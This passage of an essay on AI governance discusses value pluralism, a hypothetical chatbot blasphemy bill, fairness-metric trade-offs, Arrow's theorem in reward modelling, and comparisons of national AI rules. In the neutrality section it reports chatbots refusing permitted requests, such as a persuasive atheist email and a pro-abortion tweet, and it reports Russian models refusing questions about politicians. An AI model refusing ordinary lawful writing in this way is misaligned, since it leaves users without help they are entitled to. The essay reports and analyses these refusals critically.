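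The more serious objection is that a majority can oppress people. Gabriel argues that designers may need to constrain AI against oppressive practices even when those practices have wide support. Defenders of democracy usually reply that the losing side can win a later vote. That reply is weaker here than for most laws, because religious dissenters would have to persuade people to win, and the bill would deprive them of a common writing tool that their opponents would keep.

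### Principles that people of differing outlooks can accept

The American political philosopher John Rawls assumed that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, which he called reasonable pluralism. *Artificial Persons* (2026) sets out two ideas that Rawls built on this assumption. An overlapping consensus exists when people with different outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because people bear God's image, and a utilitarian because of the suffering it causes. Under public reason, citizens debating laws that will bind everyone should offer reasons that others can accept without sharing their faith or philosophy.

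Gabriel's 2020 paper applies these ideas to AI. Even someone who found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology could become a form of domination. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people widely regard as fair. One method is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably insist on safety and rule out uses that benefit nobody. Gabriel suggests more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

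Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argue that AI should follow principles produced by a process that treats people's competing claims fairly. They criticise the common formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, because it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. In the chatbot case, helping the pamphleteer may hurt believers, and the formula offers no basis for deciding who should give way.

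Public reason distinguishes between two arguments for the bill. Only the faith's followers can accept "This faith is true, so nobody should attack it" as a reason, while anyone could accept "These pamphlets start riots" if it were true. The sponsors would need evidence of riots, and would have to explain why chatbots should refuse to write what people are allowed to print. Behind a veil of ignorance, people who might turn out to be believers, converts or atheists would probably want protection from harassment, but few would give up the chance to question whatever religion they were born into.

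Critics ask who counts as reasonable. Schuster and Kilov, following Rawls, define reasonable moral disagreement as disagreement between coherent worldviews that are compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought. Someone who sincerely believes that the state must prevent blasphemy may fail this test and so be excluded from the discussion. Rawls partly answered this by saying that a non-liberal society may have an overlapping consensus of its own. A devout country could then pass a bill against blasphemy, provided its dissenters also endorsed the principle behind it, which they presumably don't.

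Agreement may also be more superficial than it looks, as CSET's comparison of five countries' guidance showed. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis by Anna Jobin and colleagues that found the same problem in 84 AI ethics documents. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that even real agreement on a procedure wouldn't be enough, because it leaves other sources of misalignment in place. A defender of fair processes can accept this, because engineers can still build a system badly after a fair process has settled who chooses its goals.

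Public reason is meant for laws and the people who make them. It would work badly as a rule for what chatbots say, because a chatbot limited to claims that everyone can accept couldn't help a priest write a sermon or an atheist write a reply to it.

### A tradition set down by the state

Some governments define the values themselves. China requires generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. In July 2026, Russia adopted a law on large AI models that creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. To qualify for either, a model needs confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government will establish (Pepeliaev Group, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI*, 2026). Of the five steps, the law sets out the value and the duty, and leaves the metric, the threshold and the checking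 to officials.

A government can make a respectable case for encoding its community's values in AI rules. Shared values help communities cooperate, so it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, as Gabriel says. Developers also train many chatbots mainly on Western text, so a country that makes no rules gets whatever values come with those chatbots. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nations should be free to choose how they govern AI because they start from very different positions, though it adds that the rights behind this freedom are conditional.

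It is hard to decide who speaks for a tradition. Russia's includes Leo Tolstoy, whom the Orthodox Church excommunicated in 1901 after he had spent years attacking its teaching. A chatbot that refused to help anyone make Tolstoy's arguments, in order to protect Russian tradition, would exclude the views of one of that tradition's most famous authors. The new law also lists human rights and freedoms among its principles, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). When a model criticises the Church, an assessor may therefore have to choose between the principle of protecting tradition and that of protecting rights and freedoms.

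Officials may also be pursuing security rather than tradition. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces the policy to a military doctrine that has treated values and identity as a security battlefield since at least 2014. Military publications show how officers think, but legislators may have had other aims. There is also a little evidence from Russian models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two of them, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about political figures at very high rates in Russian, and refused most often about people born in Russia. The study came out before the law, and some of the refusals only meant that a model didn't recognise a name. Still, it suggests that a rule about respect could easily end up protecting politicians.

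A state can reply that parliaments define national heritage whenever they approve a school curriculum. The comparison is fair for the Russian law, which doesn't ban other models (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*), though the government may reserve some uses for approved ones. It doesn't fit the imaginary bill, which covers every public chatbot and so would leave people no other chatbot to ask, whereas pupils can read other books after school. Russia has a rule this broad for film. A law that took effect in March 2026 bars everyone from distributing audiovisual works that "discredit" traditional values (Bondarev, 2026, *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*).

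This answer permits the chatbot bill wherever the official tradition includes a faith. By the same reasoning, a state whose official tradition is atheist could require chatbots to refuse to defend religion. Believers who support the bill would hardly accept that, which suggests they are relying on the truth of their faith rather than on a state's authority to define a tradition.

### The people most affected

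Someone who could lose their home because of an AI system has more at stake than someone who will never encounter it. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on this idea with the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Gabriel likewise argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI, its designers must pay particular attention to the worst-off.

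Affected people also know things that officials don't. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) uses the term hermeneutical injustice for what happens when others disqualify a group's ways of understanding the world. For example, some Indigenous communities hold that only certain people may tell certain stories. A drafting committee that thinks of privacy as belonging to individuals may not recognise the harm when a chatbot retells the stories to everyone.

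The chatbot case raises two problems for this answer. Suppose the religion belongs to a small Indigenous people whose ceremonies the state banned within living memory. Mockery from chatbots could add to that injury, so the community has a strong claim to protection. But a member of the same community, such as a woman who wants to criticise its elders, may have the strongest claim against the bill, and the elders are more likely than she is to get the seat on the committee. A bill that protected only this faith would also conflict with the UN committee's view that laws must not discriminate in favour of one religion.

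Defenders can reply that affected groups should have a voice in the procedure but not a veto over the result. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare the case for letting affected people decide with the case for deferring to experts on ethics. According to CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, they conclude that neither approach works alone. They propose combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against any one group taking over. A citizen assembly could supply the participation.

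Asking a language model to imagine the objections of affected people is cheaper than consulting them, but it isn't yet a good substitute. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that such simulations still fall short on contested ethical questions. It also notes that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted an actual discussion with the people affected. A real participant can refuse to be persuaded or complain that the committee has asked the wrong question.

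### State neutrality

Perhaps the state should take no side and let adults choose a chatbot as they choose a newspaper. A religious school could buy one that declines to attack its faith, and a humanist society could buy one without that restriction. No official would have to decide which criticisms are respectful enough. On this view, both the chatbot bill and a bill forcing every chatbot to write the pamphlets are wrong. The US purchasing rule on ideological neutrality differs from this approach because it requires neutral outputs.

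Where the state sets no rule, however, companies decide. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies chatbot refusals, includes one from Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku. When asked for a persuasive email encouraging atheism, the model replied that it did not create content that could be considered propaganda, an answer no law required. In another example, Meta's Llama 2 declined to draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion.

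Those models are old, but newer ones don't treat religions alike either. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared models' replies about converting from one religion to another and about the reverse, and found that they were persistently more positive in one direction. The paper doesn't call this bias, since religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and how much they demand of members.

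*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to avoid harm brings in liberal moral assumptions, for instance through policies on hate speech. It also argues that training a model to be truthful often means following expert consensus, which fits the liberal position on subjects such as climate. The argument about truthfulness seems weaker, because a model isn't taking sides when it reports a well-supported finding that one party likes. The argument about harm is harder to answer, because believers and their critics disagree about how much offence counts as harm.

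A defender of state neutrality can accept all of this, since the principle restrains governments, not companies, and customers who dislike a company's slant can leave. That defense works if another company offers an alternative. If the few companies that supply nearly everyone all refuse the same request, the pamphleteer is no better off than under the bill and has no member of parliament to complain to.

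Neutrality can't justify a whole legal framework, either. New York's law depends on a view about what is bad for children, and laws against discrimination depend on a view about equality. Neutrality is more plausible as a rule for AI outputs.

### Giving each answer its own job

The answers conflict less if a legislature uses each for a different purpose. Rights can limit what any law may do, and public reason can test the arguments offered for it. Elections can then give a parliament authority to choose among the permissible options, provided that the people most affected take part in the drafting. For AI outputs, the best starting point is to leave opinions to users and developers, with exceptions for specific harms. Tradition could still guide a chatbot's language, examples and manners. Mulligan and Bamberger similarly recommend preserving flexibility in design where possible rather than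 fixing values in the technology.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would fix somewhat more. They want every AI system to be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, and they allow values to vary once those requirements are met. But these requirements can't be used to judge the chatbot bill, because a lawful chatbot would have to obey the bill once it passed, so the bill must first be judged by another standard. The bill fails the rights and public-reason tests unless its sponsors can show a specific harm that lawful pamphlets cause only when chatbots help to write them.

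### When one country's rules reach others

A country's rules can affect products sold in other countries. A company that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe may sell the European version everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making several. Other parliaments may then copy the EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, describes the AI Act as a global benchmark that spreads this way. The effect is strongest when the market is large, the rules are strict and it is hard to make a separate version of the product for each country.

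Whether AI models meet that last condition depends on the rule. Training a separate model for each country is expensive, so rules about training are likely to affect models used in other countries too. Refusals are easier to vary, as the Russian models' behaviour in different languages suggests. If the imaginary country passed its bill, a provider could switch on the refusals only there. But the provider might find it simpler to refuse everywhere, and then one country's parliament would have restricted a tool for lawful speech in countries that did not elect it.

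Gwagwa and Mollema argue that people in the Global South are especially exposed to this. Frameworks written in the United States, the EU and China reach them along with the technology, and chatbots trained mostly on Western sources bring a Western outlook into daily life. Gwagwa and Mollema cite African scholars who worry that gendered chatbots could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded Indigenous women's rights. Drawing on philosopher Philip Pettit, they call this domination, which can occur even if nobody intends it and the people affected don't notice that they have lost options.

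The charge is strongest against how the rules are made. Gwagwa and Mollema say that Western values are not wrong in themselves, and Jobin and colleagues found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented in the ethics documents they studied. A government that copies the AI Act chooses to, but it also adopts a system that relies on European technical standards, and it may have no seat on the bodies that write them. Countries can write their own rules instead. Wa Nkongolo points to Brazil's rights-based bill and South Africa's emphasis on digital sovereignty, although the only South African law in the comparison is a data protection law.

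The usual reply is that some values are common to everyone. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Xinhua in October 2026 that people "do share a common set of values about what we think is desirable" (Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*). He also said the goal shouldn't be to impose one ethical tradition on the world. Gabriel supports the claim further by citing scholars who find justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gwagwa and Mollema accept a version of this claim themselves. They want international agreement on AI's main benefits and harms and on essential standards, based on human rights norms and with the Global South taking part.

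A shared minimum probably exists, but it is small. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support, while rights to goods and services have much less. Blasphemy rules fall outside the minimum, because the UN committee and the European court disagree about them even within human rights law. A country whose rule on religious criticism spreads abroad therefore can't defend that rule as common ground, whether it is strict or permissive.

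## What cannot be specified at once: fairness measures and combined preferences

Suppose a country bans biased credit scoring, an aim that most voters could support and that human rights and public reason could both justify. The law still needs a measure of bias, and researchers have proved that the obvious measures usually conflict. Countries face a related problem when they try to combine their citizens' values into a single ranking.

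### Three measures of fairness

An imaginary lender plans to refuse loans to anyone whom its software flags as likely to miss a payment. It first tries the software on 2,000 past borrowers, whose records show who did miss one. Half of them belong to ethnic group A and half to group B. An inspector could compare the groups in at least three ways:

- Selection rates are equal if the software flags the same share of each group.
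- Error rates are equal if the software makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of reliable payers whom it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of late payers whom it fails to flag.
- Predictive value is equal if a flag is right equally often in each group, meaning that the same share of flagged people really did miss a payment.

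All three sound like fairness, but two of them conflicted in a 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) recounts how ProPublica journalists studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, and found that COMPAS had labelled the black defendants "high risk" 1.9 times as often as the white ones. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races.

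### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the clash with an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who miss a payment (or, for COMPAS, reoffend). PPV is the predictive value, FNR is the miss rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

The equation follows from counting borrowers. In a group of *N* borrowers, *pN* miss a payment, and the software flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* borrowers who pay on time gives the false positive rate.

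If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the lender's trial, half of group A and a fifth of group B missed a payment. In both groups, the software's flags are right 80% of the time (PPV), and it fails to flag 20% of the people who missed a payment (FNR).

| | Group A | Group B |
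|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed a payment | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Paid on time | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan as one in group B.

The lender can fix this only by making another measure worse. If it raises group B's false positive rate to 20% and still catches 160 late payers, it will also wrongly flag 160 reliable payers, so only half of its flags in that group will be correct. If it cuts group A's false positive rate to 5% and keeps its flags 80% accurate, it can catch only 100 of that group's 500 late payers. If it flags 500 people in each group, at least 300 of those flagged in group B will be reliable payers.

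Chouldechova reports that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended. With those rates, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if everything else is equal. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap. The base rates may be inaccurate, since records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. Green still thinks that there is a real difference and that past and present discrimination produced it.

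Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated, so that among people in either group who score 30%, about 30% miss a payment. The other two are that late payers have the same average score in both groups, and that reliable payers do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

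Simple algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of reliable payers and *y* that of late payers. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of late payers, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, where *p* is the share of the group that pays late. If *x* and *y* are the same for two groups with different values of *p*, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. A loan officer would face the same limit even when scoring applicants by hand.

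### What a ban on bias leaves undecided

An inspector who checks predictive value will pass the lender, while one who checks false positives will find a fourfold gap. A third might apply the four-fifths test from American hiring to the loans. The lender would fail that test because it would approve 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625. A law that only says "no bias" allows all three tests, so the lender will presumably choose an inspector who checks predictive value.

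Such a law also does not settle which groups to compare or how big a gap is too big. New York City chose to compare selection rates when it regulated hiring software, whereas the EU has left the matter to a bias standard that is still in draft.

### Three replies

One reply is that lawmakers should pick the measure that suits the law's purpose. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. Selection rates are also easier for an employer to calculate than full error rates, which depend on how well the rejected applicants would have worked. But *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths test, which compares selection rates, often picks out practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do.

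*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) offers a more principled way to choose a fairness measure. Hellman thinks predictive value is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, while fairness usually concerns what the lender does. Unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, but they are a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

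That seems right about error rates but too hasty about predictive value. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things in different groups, whoever uses it has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. A legislature could reasonably require equal predictive value as a minimum and treat a gap in error rates as grounds for investigation.

Hellman's main remedy is greater accuracy, which might involve letting the software use race or sex to work out which other facts are informative about which groups. Suppose the lender's flags become 95% accurate and its miss rate falls to 5%. The false positive rates drop to 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B. Far fewer people are wrongly flagged, and the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75. But the ratio is still four to one, so a regulator who looks only at ratios would see no improvement.

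Another reply is to settle for approximate equality, which works when base rates are close. If 22% of group A and 20% of group B missed payments, the original software would have false positive rates of about 5.6% and 5%, and few people would object. This doesn't work in harder cases, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

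Green refuses to choose between the measures and would change the decision that follows the score. Even with a perfect prediction tool, which would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, courts would jail a larger share of black defendants before trial as long as their reoffending rate is higher. Green proposes reducing the disadvantages that raise the rate, for example through education and housing, and making a high score less damaging. Several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase.

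The lender could likewise offer flagged applicants a smaller loan or a flexible repayment plan. If a flag brought real help, the more harmful mistake would be to miss someone who needed it, and the software misses 20% of late payers in each group. The same figures that looked unfair when a flag meant refusal would then look fair. This reply is the most useful one when a regulator has power over the decision as well as the software. However, it doesn't change the arithmetic, and better schools would come too late for an inspector who has to certify a scoring tool next month.

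### Why EU discrimination law has no formula

EU discrimination law doesn't specify a fairness measure either, and *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that this is deliberate. A claimant must show that a rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" compared with people in a similar situation. Judges decide case by case who belongs in the comparison, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. In one case, the EU's Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany.

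Judges are just as flexible about the size of the gap. They usually describe it in vague terms, such as a rule affecting "considerably more" women than men. In the few cases with percentages, the court found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, and one of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. A smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted for years.

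Wachter and colleagues show that such figures can mislead when a group is small. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from a minority, and refuses all 100 along with 200 others. The minority makes up only a third of the people refused, so a test based on whether most of them belong to the minority finds nothing wrong. A better test compares the minority's share of the refusals, 33%, with its share of the approvals, 0%.

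They recommend a version of this second test called conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who share a relevant characteristic, such as income. Judges would treat the result as evidence and still decide the case themselves. Someone must also choose which characteristics are relevant, which can be contentious. If discrimination at work has lowered a group's incomes, comparing only people with equal incomes will hide part of the effect of that discrimination.

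This flexibility makes sense because a gap that is harmless in one setting can be serious in another. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the moral assumptions behind both fairness metrics and the court's reasoning tend to go unstated. But judges rule after somebody complains, while a software provider needs to know what is acceptable before it sells its product. Wachter and colleagues worry that in the meantime developers will choose whichever metric favours them.

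### A majority that goes round in circles

A legislature could try to settle such questions by asking which values matter most to its citizens. Suppose a parliament of 99 members, split into three blocs of 33, has to decide which aim of its chatbot rules should prevail when safety, privacy and openness conflict. Safety would mean logging conversations to catch misuse, privacy would mean banning the logs, and openness would mean letting anyone download and alter the models.

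| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Safety | Privacy | Openness |
| Blue | Privacy | Openness | Safety |
| Yellow | Openness | Safety | Privacy |

Red and Yellow prefer safety to privacy, so safety wins that vote by 66 to 33. Red and Blue prefer privacy to openness, so privacy wins by the same margin. But Blue and Yellow prefer openness to safety, so openness beats safety. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though every member's ranking is consistent.

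This lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the outcome. If the chair puts safety against privacy first and then the winner against openness, openness wins. If the first vote is privacy against openness, safety wins in the end, and if it is openness against safety, privacy does.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer way of counting won't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one, and asked for five things:

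1. The rule works whatever rankings people have. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists this condition as "unrestricted domain".
2. The result ranks all the options consistently. If safety comes above privacy and privacy above openness, safety comes above openness.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
4. The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
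5. There is no dictator, meaning no single person whose preference between two options always prevails.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second condition, as the three blocs show. Most other voting methods fail the fourth.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three voting methods pick three different winners from the same votes. Four of 23 voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to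 A, and a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and picks B. The Borda result also breaks the fourth condition, because C finishes above B but would have lost to B by 13 to 10 if A had never been an option.

This matters for AI because developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. Developers who use this method have therefore in effect chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

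Real reward models can do worse than Borda. Adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. Because a reward model has to score every answer with a single formula, it can also rank one answer below another even when everyone consulted preferred the lower-ranked answer. Such a ranking breaks Arrow's third condition.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The advice is sensible, but the conclusion is less precise than the theorem, which shows that no rule can meet all the conditions together and leaves many that meet most of them. Conitzer and colleagues respond to the theorem more constructively, proposing to relax the fourth condition and then compare the rules this allows.

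Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose at least two people each have the final say over something private, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved that no rule for making collective choices can guarantee them that say for all possible preferences and also never pick an option that everyone likes less than another. Mishra infers that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences, and proposes separate models for particular groups. Sen's result is narrower than that inference, because the conflict arises only for some combinations of preferences, typically when people mind what others do in private. If users don't care what a chatbot tells other adults, they can all have the settings they like.

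### Ways out of the voting problem

Arrow's first condition is often stronger than a country needs. Suppose parliament is deciding whether providers must keep chatbot logs for a week, a month or a year. Most members have a favourite and like the other options less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. With three options on such a scale, the middle one is nobody's last choice. In the dispute over safety, privacy and openness, each option is some bloc's last choice, so they can't be arranged this way. Parliaments can therefore avoid some cycles by voting on one matter of degree at a time, though many decisions about AI involve several at once.

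Information richer than rankings, such as scores, also helps. Suppose Red gives safety 10 points, privacy 9 and openness 0. Blue gives privacy 10, openness 4 and safety 0, while Yellow gives openness 10, safety 5 and privacy 4. The rankings are the same as before, but privacy now wins with 23 points to 15 for safety and 14 for openness, mostly because Red likes it nearly as much as safety.

Pairwise choices hide this kind of difference. Halpern and colleagues note that when people split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps that detest each other's choice. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases. However, people can exaggerate their scores, and one person's nine may not mean the same as another's. Combining the scores also requires a value judgement. An answer worth two points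 to everyone has the same total as one worth three to half the people and one to the rest, but a rule that multiplies the scores ranks the first higher.

Another rule, the Borda count, tends to favour options that most people can live with over ones that some love and others hate, although critics say it rewards blandness. With the three blocs it produces a tie, since each option gets 99 points. No rule that treats all members alike and all options alike could pick a single winner from those rankings, because the three options are in the same position.

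Such a rule could still use a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mix of options would beat it on average. Here, each option would have a one-in-three chance. That might suit a chatbot that answers a contested question thousands of times a day, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer may be unfair. A statute is a much poorer fit, because providers need to know whether they have to keep logs.

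### Choosing without a perfect rule

Some choices are still better than others despite these theorems. A scoring tool that produces more false positives and more false negatives than another in both groups is worse by any sensible standard of accuracy, and a voting rule that overrides a unanimous preference is hard to defend. Some reasons for choosing among the remaining options are also better than others. For example, a wrongful refusal matters more when the applicant has nowhere else to borrow, which is a reason to give false positives more weight.

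The theorems do rule out a law that leaves the choice to engineers on the assumption that they will find a measure or voting rule that satisfies everyone. Legislators can choose for themselves or name a body to do it, but either way it helps to choose early. A regulator who picks the fairness measure before seeing any provider's figures can't pick it to suit a favoured company, and a parliament that fixes the order of its votes before the blocs state their preferences gives its chair much less power over the result.

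## What national AI rules say: comparisons of the texts

When legislators choose a measure for a value, or name a body to choose one, they write that choice into the rules. Several research teams have therefore compared national AI rules by sorting the provisions into categories and counting them. The counts show which topics lawmakers write about most. Researchers have to read the provisions more closely to learn whether two countries that require transparency require the same thing, and whether the provisions are binding.

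### Counting principles, then requirements

Before there were many AI laws to compare, researchers compared ethics guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin and colleagues coded 84 sets of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Trust, the central idea of the EU expert group's guidelines from the same year, appeared in 28, and solidarity in six.

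The categories are broad, though. "Justice and fairness" covers equality, equity, inclusion, diversity, non-discrimination and accessibility, among other things. A guideline that calls for treating every applicant alike and one that calls for similar results across groups would each add one to the same total, even though the US Office of Legal Counsel opposed the four-fifths rule over this difference. The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a whole chapter.

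*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) uses much finer categories. It compares 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States for Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation in more than 50 jurisdictions. Digital Policy Alert says its team went through the rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision using a list of 74 requirements, which Giardini and Fritz had derived from the OECD's five principles.

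A comparison of the texts found that governments prioritize AI principles differently, though most concentrate on accountability and fairness. Governments that pursue the same principle often choose different requirements. Even when they choose the same requirement, its details differ in ways that make it harder for a company to comply everywhere.

Two countries could both say they had implemented the OECD's transparency principle while requiring different things. According to *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024), governments worry both that people may mistake a machine for a human and that people can't tell what lies behind an AI system's decision. One country might respond by making chatbots identify themselves, and another by making lenders explain refusals. A lender that followed only the first country's rule could tell applicants that software had rejected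 them without saying why.

The two studies can't establish a trend from transparency in the guidelines of 2019 to accountability and fairness in the rulebooks of 2024, because their methods differ. Jobin and colleagues counted how many guidelines mention a principle, whereas Giardini and Fritz coded the individual provisions of 11 rulebooks.

The choice of categories also affects what researchers can find. A team that starts from the OECD's five principles has no obvious place to record a value that the OECD left out. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) avoids this by building its categories from the texts themselves. For example, it has a broad category for supporting national research and, within that, a specific one for training more skilled AI workers. This method can pick up unexpected goals, but it depends more on the researchers'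 judgement, and its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

### The same words in company policies

AI companies use much of the same vocabulary as legislators. *Value-driven AI Governance* (Scharlach, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Act with policy documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google AI, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The researchers counted how often value words appeared, then read them in context to see what each meant and who was responsible for acting on it.

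The Act and the companies largely share seven values: accuracy, authenticity, control, improvement, privacy, safety and security. Fairness and transparency, which ranked highest in the 2019 survey of guidelines, are not among the seven.

Privacy, safety and security usually mean the same thing in both sets of documents, but "improvement" does not. For example, one stated purpose of the AI Act is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market, while a company might write that it uses customers' conversations to improve its models, and a word count would show these two uses as agreement. *New paper* (2026), an announcement of the published study from ZeMKI, a research centre at the University of Bremen, also lists authenticity among the words whose meaning differs.

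The documents also differ on who is responsible for accuracy and control. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems are accurate enough for their purpose. If a company's terms tell users to check every answer, the company still endorses accuracy but has passed much of the work to its customers.

In the January 2026 preprint, Scharlach and colleagues concluded that companies use words with several meanings to claim that they serve the public interest while avoiding substantial accountability. The December announcement is milder and reports only that public and private actors partly differ in how they specify values. The milder claim is easier to defend, because comparing texts can show that responsibility has moved but not why. Terms of use are a contract with the user, so one would expect them to focus on users' obligations whatever the company's motives.

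### How much of it is binding

A voluntary guide may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, but a company that ignores the guide faces no penalty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and therefore assesses a country's whole collection of laws, strategies and guidance instead of its best-known document.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, in the EU and 19 countries that host no developer of the most advanced models. Five researchers searched official texts for four kinds of provision: assessing serious risks, testing or verifying AI, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded the legal force of each provision, and when a complete search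 found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for every jurisdiction.

By 30 July 2026, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four topics, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions' rules are becoming similar in form but differ in legal force.

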